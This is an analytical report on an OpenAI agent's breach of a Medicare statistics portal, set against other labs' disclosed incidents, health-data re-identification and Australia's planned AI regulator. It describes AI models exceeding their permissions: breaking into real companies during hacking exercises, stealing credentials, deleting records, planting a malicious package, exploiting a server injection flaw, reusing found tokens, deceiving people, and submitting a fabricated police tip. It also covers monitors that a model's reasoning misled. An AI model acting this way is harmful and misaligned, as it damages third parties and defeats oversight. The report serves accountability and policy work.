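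Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that Michael Duffy, a law academic at Monash University, expects difficulties with proof and with "working out if harms were foreseeable". OpenAI would point out that no AI agent was known to have broken into a government website before, and that the Hugging Face attack was still three weeks away. A court should ignore anything the company learned only afterwards. That leaves the failed break-in by an agent in training on 8 May, the agents found online on 26 May and the reported staff warnings. These gave OpenAI reason to expect that some agent would access something it shouldn't, though not Medicare specifically. On those facts, a prosecutor would probably win on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps, particularly if OpenAI had to prove that its precautions were adequate.

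Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks civil penalties would be "much more useful" than the criminal offence. He compares the scheme to workplace safety law, in which unreasonable conduct draws a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can bring criminal charges. The Medicare breach would fit the civil level well. Under it, a regulator could have acted on poor containment and monitoring before an agent got into any system.

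Walsh told the Guardian in November that fines had failed against companies this wealthy and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. He is right about fines of A$198,000, though a penalty tied to turnover, as in the bribery offence, would be harder to ignore. But the failure-to-prevent offence, as published, makes the company liable, not its executives, so parliament would have to add personal liability to achieve what Walsh wants. OpenAI is studying the recommendations and has promised to work with the government on drafting the legislation, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026).

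## What other AI companies disclosed

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other people's computers that year. Most of the break-ins happened during hacking exercises, when a model told to attack a fictional target attacked a real one. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins during ordinary tasks, including one that closely resembles the Medicare breach.

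### Hacking exercises that hit real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, carried out after the Hugging Face attack, of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The review found that Claude had broken into three organisations. All three break-ins happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to get into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the exercises.

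In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company was real.

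In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, partly because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew much of this assessment in September. By then it had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging fact in the July account, but it may have been luck, since the model kept attacking in most reruns.

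*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, during another of Irregular's exercises. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped each time when it found that it had reached a real company. Irregular told the developers involved in late July, but Google did not confirm the incidents until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google kept quiet "for months". If Google first learned of the incidents from Irregular, the delay was seven or eight weeks.

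Meta disclosed much less. In early August it acknowledged that a model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" during testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the security problems behind the Gemini incidents had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. These disclosures aren't independent evidence of how often models break into systems, because one contractor's mistakes contributed to several of the incidents.

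The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported another case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute's testers had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately rather than by accident, and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Liu and Gold wrote in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that the model had used fake identities to deceive real people and had tried to plant malicious code.

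### Break-ins during ordinary work

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, are more useful for understanding the Medicare breach because some began with harmless work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the closest match. Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it. Claude found a script on the university's server that returned any file requested, and used it to copy the script's own code. The code had an injection flaw, which Claude used to run commands on the server.

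Like the Medicare agent, Claude had a research task and no instruction to attack anything, yet it ran commands on a stranger's machine. This is the best evidence so far that this kind of breach is not limited to OpenAI's models, though it is a single case and the details come from Anthropic.

Two other cases resemble what OpenAI's agents did in New South Wales and Victoria. Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, the model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the usual fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, which mainly breached Anthropic's own restrictions.

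Anthropic says some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies, and that it notified each one and briefed the White House. It withheld their names, partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check the company's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

### The false murder tip

One case in the October report involved a false police tip rather than a break-in. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of those pages had a police form for tips about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. At 11.27 pm on 18 July, Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The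 website gave no description of a suspect. The tip was flagged as spam and never reached homicide investigators, and the police did not explain why.

Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid using forms. The company thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, although it says further analysis may change its view.

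The Medicare agent and Claude both typed text into a public form. The agent's text made the Australian server run commands its owner had never made available, while the Philadelphia server accepted Claude's text as a tip, as it was built to do. Claude didn't bypass any barrier or read anything private, and the police saw no sign of a breach. The problem was the tip itself, a fabricated statement that appeared to come from a witness. A person who did this deliberately might be in trouble for lying to the police, but probably not for hacking.

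A break-in can expose whatever a server holds, whereas a false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. Repairing the website wouldn't have stopped the false tip, and software that blocks requests containing commands would have let it through because it was ordinary English. Anthropic would have had to stop the model from submitting forms or keep it off live websites. The company has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works.

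Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, the same word Albanese had used. The delay was longer than that, at 81 days. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October (Anthropic gives the date as 8 October). OpenAI's email came 83 days after the Medicare breach, but OpenAI had known for at least 29 days, while Anthropic had known for nine or ten, so the police complaint is mainly about poor monitoring. Anthropic says it gave notice as soon as its technical review was complete, but nine days is a long time to review a three-sentence tip.

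### The incidents side by side

| Model | Event (2026) | Task | System reached | Known harm | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Hacking exercise | Third parties' systems | Details not public | Six to eight months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April–July | Hacking exercise | Company with the target's name | Data taken, records deleted | Up to four months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April–July | Hacking exercise | PyPI and a security company | Malicious code on 15 systems, credentials stolen | Up to four months |
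| Anthropic research model | April–July | Hacking exercise | One company's application | Unauthorised access | Up to four months |
| Gemini | May | Hacking exercise | Three companies | Unauthorised access | Not public |
| Meta model | Not public | Security test | Third-party service | Not public | Not public |
| Claude Mythos 5, in UK test | Reported 4 August | Hacking test | Live internet | Real people deceived | Not public |
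| Claude Mythos Preview | Not public | Scientific analysis | University server | Commands run | Not public |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not public | Not public | Local government map server | Queries with found tokens | Not public |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not public | Statistics project | State agency database | Fee avoided | Not public |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 July | Example tasks on random pages | Police tip form | False tip, caught as spam | 81 days |

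Anthropic gave the fastest notice. It began its review on 23 July, identified three incidents the next day and wrote to the three organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published. Like Services Australia, the two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions into their systems.

### Anthropic's evidence about Australia

The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also sent representatives to Australia for the parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that the company knew of no case in which Claude had interacted with Australian government systems without authorisation. "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked," he said, according to Information Age.

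Orr said that Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. According to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the company's "zero data retention" policy meant he couldn't say whether customers had used Claude on Australian government systems. Where that policy applies, Anthropic keeps no record of what a customer and the model exchanged. This protects customers' privacy, but a customer's agent could have done what OpenAI's did without leaving Anthropic a transcript to find. OpenAI's review has a similar gap, since the company describes it as a search of its own training and evaluation runs.

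Orr's answer covered only Australian government systems. Anthropic had found the Philadelphia tip eight days before the hearing, and it disclosed the cases involving American agencies three days after the hearing. Those disclosures don't contradict Orr, but they show that finding no cases involving Australian government systems did not mean there were none involving other governments.

### Why the companies' counts don't compare

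Anthropic has far more published incidents than Google or Meta, but it has also published much more about where it looked for them.

| Company | Records searched | Outside check | What it has reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 petabytes of its own records, still under review in October | METR, on Hugging Face only, with two days' access to the full data | Break-ins, possible flaws and selected misbehaviour |
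| Anthropic | 141,006 test runs, then about 481 million transcripts | METR, under an initial eight-week agreement | Break-ins, then also a false tip and evaded restrictions |
| Google | Not public | None known | Three break-ins, after a newspaper's report |
| Meta | Not public | None known | One break-in |
| Microsoft | Not public | None known | None known |

The companies also have different thresholds for what they disclose. OpenAI at first left out its agents' activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare because it considered the activity too minor, whereas Anthropic's October report includes even link-shortening. If OpenAI had used Anthropic's threshold, its total would presumably be much higher.

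Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Those runs were security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, so the rate doesn't apply to a model looking up medicine spending. OpenAI has published no equivalent figure.

How thoroughly a company searches can even reverse the ranking. On average,

incidents found = incidents that happened × share the search detects

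Suppose one company has 10 incidents and detects 80% of them, while another has 40 and detects 5%. The first would report eight and the second two. The public would conclude that the first company's agents had caused four times as many incidents as the second's, when they had caused a quarter as many.

The same problem affects a report of "none found". If a search detects each incident independently, then

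chance of finding none = (1 − detection rate)^(number of incidents)

If a company had three incidents, a search with a 90% chance of detecting each one would miss all three only once in a thousand times, while a search with a 20% chance would miss all three about half the time. Orr's statement could therefore be strong or very weak evidence, depending on Anthropic's detection rate, which the company has not published.

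Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million it flagged. According to Anthropic, the wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search that detects half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The four were also unusually conspicuous, with runs lasting about 10 to 34 hours, and an improper request during a routine lookup is much easier to miss.

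Anthropic published that result on 9 September and found the Philadelphia tip 19 days later. The tip may have been outside the transcripts Anthropic had searched, or the search may have missed it or rated it as minor.

Using AI to do the reading adds another risk. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack on PyPI because the model's reasoning that everything was simulated misled them too. An outside check should help. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, the lab behind the study of agents' traces on urlquery.net, said the October disclosure "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". His lab does this kind of work, so he has an interest in the idea, but he is right that a company can't show that its own search was reliable by reporting what it found. According to *How did 1,200 OpenAI agents go rogue?*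 (Riehl, 2026), OpenAI let METR use its full dataset on the Hugging Face attack for only two days. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, but the agreement covers the four break-ins, not the claim about Australia.

An outsider could measure the detection rate directly by planting records of quiet intrusions among a company's logs and counting how many the search finds. OpenAI's log of the Medicare run would be a good model for these records. If Anthropic's search caught 95 out of 100 of them, its failure to find any real intrusions would be strong evidence that there were few or none, at least in the transcripts it covered.

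Silence is even harder to interpret. Microsoft may have had no incidents, may not have searched for any, or may have found some and not published them. In September, Sabin described Google as one of the only AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security breach during testing, but Google had by then known for seven or eight weeks that Gemini had broken into three companies.

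## What the breach means for AI and health data

The Medicare breach did patients little harm, largely because of the kind of data Services Australia kept on that server. Health agencies hold data in three main forms, and the damage an intruder can do depends heavily on which form the server holds.

| Kind of data | What one line describes | Who can normally get it | Did the June agent reach it? |
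|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate table | A total, such as visits to general practitioners in Victoria in May | Anyone | Yes |
| De-identified unit records | One service or prescription for one unnamed patient | Approved researchers, under conditions | No evidence of it |
| Identified patient records | A named person's care | The patient, their clinicians and staff who need it | No evidence of it |

The agent also read some of the portal's own program files and settings, which are not health data.

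### The same flaw on a server with unit records

If a statistics portal looks up ready-made totals, an intruder who takes control of it gets only those totals. A portal that counts individual claims for each request can be much riskier, because it needs permission to read those claims and the intruder can use that permission too. The two designs can have identical web forms, and nobody has said publicly which one the Medicare portal uses.

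An intruder could copy a file of unit records in one visit, and the agency could never get the copy back. Patients' medical histories can't be changed after a leak the way a password can. If the intruder were an AI agent, a copy would probably also end up in its developer's logs, leaving the developer with millions of medical histories it hadn't requested.

It might seem that records without names would still be fairly safe. Australia tested that idea in 2016, with Medicare data.

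### The 2016 release of Medicare claims

On 1 August 2016, the federal health department published the claims of a random 10% of patients online. The sample covered Medicare services from 1984 to 2014 and subsidised medicines from 2003 to 2014, about 3 billion lines in all. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (2018), counted about 2.5 million people in it, while researchers who studied it counted 2.9 million. People downloaded the data about 1,500 times before the department took it down on 8 September.

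The department had tried to protect patients and doctors. It left out names and addresses, scrambled ID numbers, gave only the year of birth, merged the states into four regions, removed rare services, and shifted each patient's dates by up to 14 days.

The scrambling of doctors' ID numbers was the first protection to fail. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague told the government that they had recovered every doctor's ID number using only public information (*Deanonymizing the Medicare Benefits Schedule (MBS) and Pharmaceutical Benefits Schedule (PBS) dataset*, 2016). The department had used each ID as the starting point for a random number generator, which always gives the same output from the same starting point, so anyone who guessed the method could recover the original IDs. People on Twitter had been discussing this weakness for weeks.

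The team then looked for patients without unscrambling anything. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) describes how Vanessa Teague searched for herself. The sample included 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Of these, 59 had given birth in both 2006 and 2011, as she had, and 23 of those were in her home state. None of them matched her children's exact birthdays, so she was not in the sample. If she had been, facts that many people share online would have singled her out. More than 55,000 women in the data had a unique pattern of childbirth, and shifting the dates by up to 90 days would still have left more than 9,000 unique.

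The team ran 43 searches using news stories and Wikipedia pages about well-known Australians, and found seven unique matches. The matches included three current or former members of parliament and a professional footballer, according to the University of Melbourne's *Research reveals de-identified patient data can be re-identified*. A unique match can still be wrong, because the right person may be among the 90% of Australians outside the sample. The researchers thought three or four of the seven were probably correct.

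The team checked its matches against aggregate tables published by the agency that is now Services Australia. The tables gave the number of services by month, state and ten-year age range, and 27% of the entries were for a single service. Former prime minister Kevin Rudd's publicly reported heart operation in August 2011 was the only one of its kind for that month and age range. Rudd was not in the sample, but the tables would have made a matching record much easier to confirm. The tables also exposed mistakes. One promising match to a senator failed because they showed four patients where the team had expected one.

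Aggregate data is therefore much safer than unit records, but it isn't always anonymous. The usual remedy is to hide small numbers. For example, the agency that runs the separate American Medicare program hides any table entry of fewer than 11 patients, according to *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of privacy in medical AI.

The portal has no local medicine figures. In a small town, one patient on an expensive drug could account for most of the total. Agencies often leave figures out to protect privacy, though Services Australia hasn't said whether that was its reason. An agent that treats every missing number as an obstacle may undo a privacy protection.

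### What changed afterwards, and what the law still allows

The regulator found that the health department had breached the Privacy Act by disclosing doctors' personal information and preparing the data carelessly. No one could produce a formal record of the decision to publish. The department gave a legally enforceable undertaking to improve. It stopped publishing linkable Medicare and medicines records and instead released them only to approved research organisations under a formal agreement. The government also published a process for agencies to follow before releasing sensitive unit records.

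The government also responded with a bill to make re-identifying published government data a crime, but the bill failed. Culnane and colleagues had objected that it would deter people from reporting privacy weaknesses, while agencies that published badly protected data would face no criminal penalty.

The regulator and the researchers never agreed on whether patients were identifiable. The regulator concluded that they were not "reasonably identifiable", because matching them took many steps and the risk to any one patient was very low. The Melbourne team's 2019 paper, *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, disputed this because the team had already matched several patients with confidence. The regulator was probably right about a patient picked at random, whose operations nobody has written about. The risk is higher for a politician or an athlete, or for anyone whose former partner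 remembers the dates of their operations.

The finding also matters because records are not legally "personal information" if the patients in them are not reasonably identifiable. After a theft of unit records, a company or a minister could say that no personal information had leaked and be legally correct, even though some patients could be identified. That assurance was much stronger in September, when it came with a finding that the agent had read no patient-level records.

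AI may change whether data legally counts as identifiable, because the test depends on how much effort identification takes. An explainer from the University of Melbourne notes that a person may not be reasonably identifiable if the steps are "excessively time-consuming or costly". *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) points out that matching records used to need expertise and a lot of manual work, which in practice held attackers back. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave ordinary AI tools with web search 24 anonymised interviews with scientists. After a few plain-language prompts, the tools linked six interviews to particular published works. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports that another team later identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection, and that agents can work out identities during harmless analysis without being told to.

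Scientists who describe their own research are unusually easy to identify, so those rates don't apply to medical claims. But Culnane and colleagues found their matches by reading news stories and turning them into database searches, and an agent can do that continuously. An agency that used the 2018 finding today would be relying on a judgement about how much work people were willing to do.

### What auditors had found at Services Australia

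The Australian National Audit Office, which examines federal agencies for parliament, reported in 2024 that Services Australia was "partly effective" at managing cyber security incidents. The agency had an incident response plan and a system for sorting security alerts, but it had set no time limits for assessing and escalating the alerts. Its registers of critical systems were incomplete, and it did not test whether it could restore data from backups. The agency agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it.

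A second audit, the Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Privacy of Client Information in Services Australia* (2025), came out six months before the breach and reached the same verdict on privacy. Services Australia holds data on about 27.5 million people. The audit office counted 6,042 privacy incidents there over three years, or five to six a day. Breaches serious enough to report to the regulator rose from 50 in 2023–24 to 89 in 2024–25. The agency missed the 30-day legal limit for assessing suspected breaches in two earlier years but met it in 2024–25. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency's own auditors had warned about the limit in September 2023.

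These findings do not explain the breach. The auditors examined how the agency responds to incidents and looks after clients' information, and an agency with excellent plans for both could still have had an injection flaw in a statistics form. A high incident count can also mean that staff are good at reporting incidents. The 2024 finding on time limits is the most relevant, since OpenAI's email sat unread for a day and a half. But that finding concerned security alerts, not an inbox for tips, and the agency may have fixed the problem by 2026.

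### The theft from Partnered Health

On 23 June 2026, four days after the agent entered the portal, Partnered Health, which owns 57 general practices and skin cancer clinics, learned that an intruder had accessed its data. Wisbey (2026) reported in *Medical information stolen in major cyberattack* that the theft affected at least 21 of the 57, in four states and the Australian Capital Territory. The intruder took names, addresses, dates of birth, Medicare numbers, consultation notes, referral letters and test results from some clinics.

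No one has linked this theft to an AI agent. The files include patients' names, so a thief doesn't need to match records to identify people. They can impersonate a patient to claim payments, write a convincing scam message that mentions last month's blood test, or threaten to publish the notes.

The work of limiting the damage is also on another scale. In July, Services Australia (2026) published a plan to compare its records with details of about 200,050 people whose Medicare or Centrelink numbers the theft exposed or may have exposed. The agency adds protection to each matching record and watches for suspicious changes. If it sees any, it can contact the person, restrict online access or investigate payments. These measures protect people against fraud, but nothing can make stolen consultation notes private again.

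The portal breach was trivial compared with the Partnered Health theft. But that thief was presumably looking for valuable records, whereas OpenAI's agent was looking for an average. Health agencies could once assume that a server with nothing worth stealing would attract few serious intruders, but now an agent may try to break into one because a table is missing.

### What health agencies should change

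Agencies should first find their old reporting programs and check what each can reach. Statistics sites are easy to neglect because they hold no secrets, but if one shares a database or a password with a claims system, an attacker can use it to reach the claims. In the safest design, staff produce the tables on a closed network and publish them as ordinary files, so the site has no live program that visitors can send instructions to. Visitors lose some choice over what the tables show.

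A live form worth keeping should accept only the input it needs. In the portal's item field, for example, the server could reject anything except digits, commas and hyphens. OpenAI hasn't said which field its agent used, but the same approach works for drop-down menus, where the server can check each value against a fixed list.

Telling agents from people is much less promising. Heavy traffic from a cloud company's addresses suggests a machine, but that machine could be running a university researcher's download script. An agent using an ordinary browser at a modest pace may look like a person, and the sender controls labels such as the "oai" tag on requests to the US Department of Education. Blocking suspected agents may also push them towards intermediaries, as happened with urlquery.net, and make them harder to trace. An agency should still limit the rate of requests and set an alarm for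 text that looks like commands, which it can refuse without knowing who sent it.

Federal security policy already sets requirements for agencies that authorise AI systems, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. Those requirements cover the AI an agency chooses to use, so they would not have helped Services Australia with an agent that someone else had sent.

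### Hospitals that run their own agents

A hospital's agent is in a more dangerous position than OpenAI's was, because the hospital gives it a login and a place inside the network. *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) quotes Findlay Whitelaw of Exabeam, who argues that organisations can't rely on an agent's instructions and need to see "what it actually does". Exabeam sells security software, but the Medicare breach supports her argument.

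Suppose a doctor asks an agent to summarise a patient's test results, and the pathology system refuses the request. If the system is busy, the agent can reasonably try again. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the doctor, not look for another account, another route to the same data or a copy on a shared drive. A hospital can put this rule in the agent's instructions, but it should also enforce it in the harness by giving the agent an account that opens only the records its task needs and suspending it after a second refusal. Many record systems let clinicians override a restriction in an emergency if they record the reason, but an agent should have to ask a clinician to do so.

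Some Australian hospitals have more basic security work to do first. Cyber Daily's *Health check* (2026) reports that an audit of four local health districts in New South Wales found three had no cyber security plan. Even so, more than 40% of Australian doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes, according to a Digital Rights Watch report cited in Cullen's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (2026). A scribe that only writes notes can't break into other systems, but it handles highly sensitive data, and a vendor could later connect it to those systems.

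### Who has to be told

An organisation covered by the Privacy Act must notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. That clearly covers stolen consultation notes but not a table of totals. Unit records are less clear-cut because of the dispute over who is identifiable. An agency that loses unit records would do better to report the loss than to spend weeks arguing that it doesn't have to.

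The 2025 privacy audit also found that a clinic or insurer that leaks Medicare numbers has no duty to tell Services Australia, the organisation best placed to stop someone misusing them. The auditors recommended arrangements for prompt notice, and the Attorney-General's Department agreed.

Doctors remain accountable for a breach of patient data even if it begins with the company that supplies their AI tool, according to InSight+ (2026), an Australian medical publication. A hospital's contract should therefore specify how quickly the vendor must report an agent's misconduct, which named person it must notify, and which logs it must provide.

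### The case for keeping statistics open

Closing the portal to the public would protect hardly anyone, though the reaction would be understandable. Even with a login page, any account holder could have exploited the flaw. Researchers, journalists and patients would also lose an easy way to check how the government spends their money.

The health department had good reasons for its 2016 release too. It hoped researchers would use the records to work out which treatments help, for whom and at what cost, and many researchers welcomed the data. Culnane and colleagues, who showed the danger of the release, still wanted researchers to have access. They proposed releasing aggregate tables to everyone and individual records only under controlled conditions. They also defended the department's decision to publish its scrambling method, because secrecy would have made the weakness harder for them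 to find without making the method safer.

The strongest objection is that every new table helps someone confirm a match, as the old Medicare tables did. That is a reason to check tables before publishing them. An agency can hide small numbers, or use differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random error so that no one person's presence changes a total noticeably. For more detailed material, such as case summaries, it can attack its own data first. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a method in which a language model picks out clues and produces a shortlist that contains the real patient with a chosen probability. If the list is too short, the agency removes more detail or keeps the document back. The paper cites a risk threshold of 0.09 from Ontario's privacy regulator. If everyone on the list is equally likely to be the patient, that works out at

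1 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 11 people

which is almost the same as the American rule for tables.

These protections disadvantage small communities most, because their figures are the most likely to be withheld from public tables. Yet a town with unusually high spending on a medicine may have the most to learn from those figures. A researcher with a good reason can apply for the detailed records, though this takes longer than a web search. An agent that finds a figure withheld should report that getting it requires an application.

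## Australia's planned AI safety regulator

On 10 November, the government published the recommendations of its rapid review, and Albanese announced a new regulator. In the review's main recommendation on reporting, officials asked the government only to consider new rules, whereas Albanese promised a law. News reports have often treated the recommendations and the announcement as one package.

### The rapid review

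The prime minister's department, PM&C, led the review, working with Services Australia and the other agencies on Albanese's taskforce. The department issued the terms of reference on 24 September, the day Albanese disclosed the breach, and the government released the recommendations 47 days later. The review's stated objective was to find out whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing were fit for a cyber incident involving AI. Officials were not asked to decide what OpenAI had done wrong.

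The review team made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. PM&C had commissioned recommendations for five purposes:

- **Reporting:** which AI incidents and AI-discovered flaws people must report, and how.
- **Coordination:** which agency does what, and when it must alert others.
- **Company duties:** what AI firms must tell the government during an incident, and how they must cooperate.
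- **Deterrence:** whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement are adequate.
- **Defence:** how to strengthen agencies' own networks against AI.

Recommendations 3 and 4 are about reporting, while recommendation 8, on criminal law, is about deterrence. In recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), officials advised the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This would cover "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", among other things, so the duty would be wider than reporting break-ins.

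Recommendation 4 calls for options to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protections for AI developers "and others" who disclose them. The model is Australia's existing "Limited Use" protection, which restricts what officials can do with information that an organisation voluntarily gives the Coordinator or the Directorate about a cyber attack. The law does this so that organisations can ask for help without giving a regulator evidence against them. A regulator can still use its own powers to obtain the same facts, so the protection isn't immunity.

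Australia wrote that protection for victims, not for developers whose agents break into someone else's server. Protecting a developer's report could still be worthwhile, since the developer may be the only one who knows about the intrusion, as OpenAI was in August. But if parliament also creates the offence proposed in recommendation 8, a company's report could become evidence against it, which would give its lawyers a reason to delay reporting. Protecting only reports that arrive on time would be a sensible compromise. The words "and others" could matter just as much if they come to include employees, since some OpenAI staff reportedly warned about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack.

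The government published only the review's recommendations and kept the report itself secret. *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026), from Australia's national newswire, AAP, was nonetheless introduced as covering the review's "findings". Albanese suggested that the report was withheld for national security. That is plausible for details of how agencies defend their networks, but much less so for an account of who opened which email and when, most of which Gallagher released two weeks later.

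Because the report is secret, the public also cannot check what ministers said about it. Richard Marles said it "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place", Information Age reported, and that the responsible agencies were among the best in the world. Services Australia had missed both a serious flaw in a public form and an agent's use of it. He may still be right about the agencies, but readers cannot see how the review team reconciled those facts with his conclusion. The government could have published a version with the sensitive parts removed.

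### What Albanese announced

The regulator would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to McGuirk. The government uses "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced models of the day. Under the six obligations that the government is considering, a company would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of a model's development and deployment
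2. identify and manage serious risks from its models
3. rapidly notify the Australian government of incidents
4. allow independent evaluation of its models
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, would carry out the independent assessments, while the regulator would check compliance and impose penalties. Separating these jobs has some merit, because companies may be more open with a technical team that can't fine them. But the arrangement also puts the testers inside a department whose job includes helping industry grow.

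The idea of compulsory reporting predates Albanese's disclosure of the breach. On 18 September, six days before Albanese's press conference, cmwlsn (2026) wrote in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* that the government's proposed national standards for AI companies and data centres included safety arrangements for frontier models. The inclusion pleasantly surprised cmwlsn, since experts had been asking for it with little sign of success. The Prime Minister's office learned of the Medicare breach only about a day later, so the breach probably did not inspire the proposal, though it gave the government a local example.

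Some early coverage overstated how far the plan had advanced. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, but So wrote that it "has established" the regulator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reported that Australia would require companies to report hacks, while EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) stressed that the review had created no reporting rule and set no start date. Both were right, because Stanciuc was describing the government's plan and EconoTimes was describing the review.

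| Matter | What the government has decided | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | To create one | When it starts |
| Penalties | The regulator will enforce "significant" ones | The amounts |
| Incident reporting | To make "rapid" notice compulsory | The deadline and the exact definition of an incident |
| Model assessments | The AI Safety Institute will do them | Whether they include models used only inside a company |
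| Protected disclosure | To explore options | Whether there will be any protection |
| Criminal law | To consider reform | Whether there will be a new offence, and its wording |

The government commits to very little by accepting a recommendation to "consider" something. But ministers have gone further than the review on reporting. Home affairs minister Tony Burke spoke of "the mandatory reporting when artificial intelligence goes rogue" as if it were settled, and wanted it to happen immediately, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government would now be embarrassed to introduce a bill without mandatory reporting.

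The parliamentary AI committee published its final report in late November. Technology executives interviewed for Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the report's recommendations a solid start, provided the government acts on them. In early December, the regulator was still at the planning stage.

### OpenAI's 29 days and other deadlines

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at least 29 days after documenting the breach. Several existing laws have shorter deadlines, but none clearly applied. The table assumes that each law did apply and counts its deadline from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have documented the breach.

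| Rule | Time allowed | Who reports to whom | Did it cover the breach? | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: critical infrastructure | 12 hours for a significant impact, otherwise 72 hours | The operator, to the Australian Signals Directorate | No | 15 August at the latest |
| EU: code of practice for general-purpose AI | 5 days for a serious cyber security breach | The developer, to the EU's AI Office | Probably not | 17 August |
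| California: frontier AI law | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | No | 27 August |
| Australia: data breaches | 30 days to assess, then as soon as practicable | The holder of the data, to the privacy regulator and those affected | No | Assessment due by 11 September |
| What OpenAI did | At least 29 days | OpenAI, to a public mailbox | – | Sent 10 September |

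Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires the operator of an important asset to report any cyber incident that affects it. The only health assets on the Act's list are hospitals with intensive care units, so the Act does not cover a statistics website. It also places the duty to report on the victim, because parliament did not expect intruders to report their own breaches.

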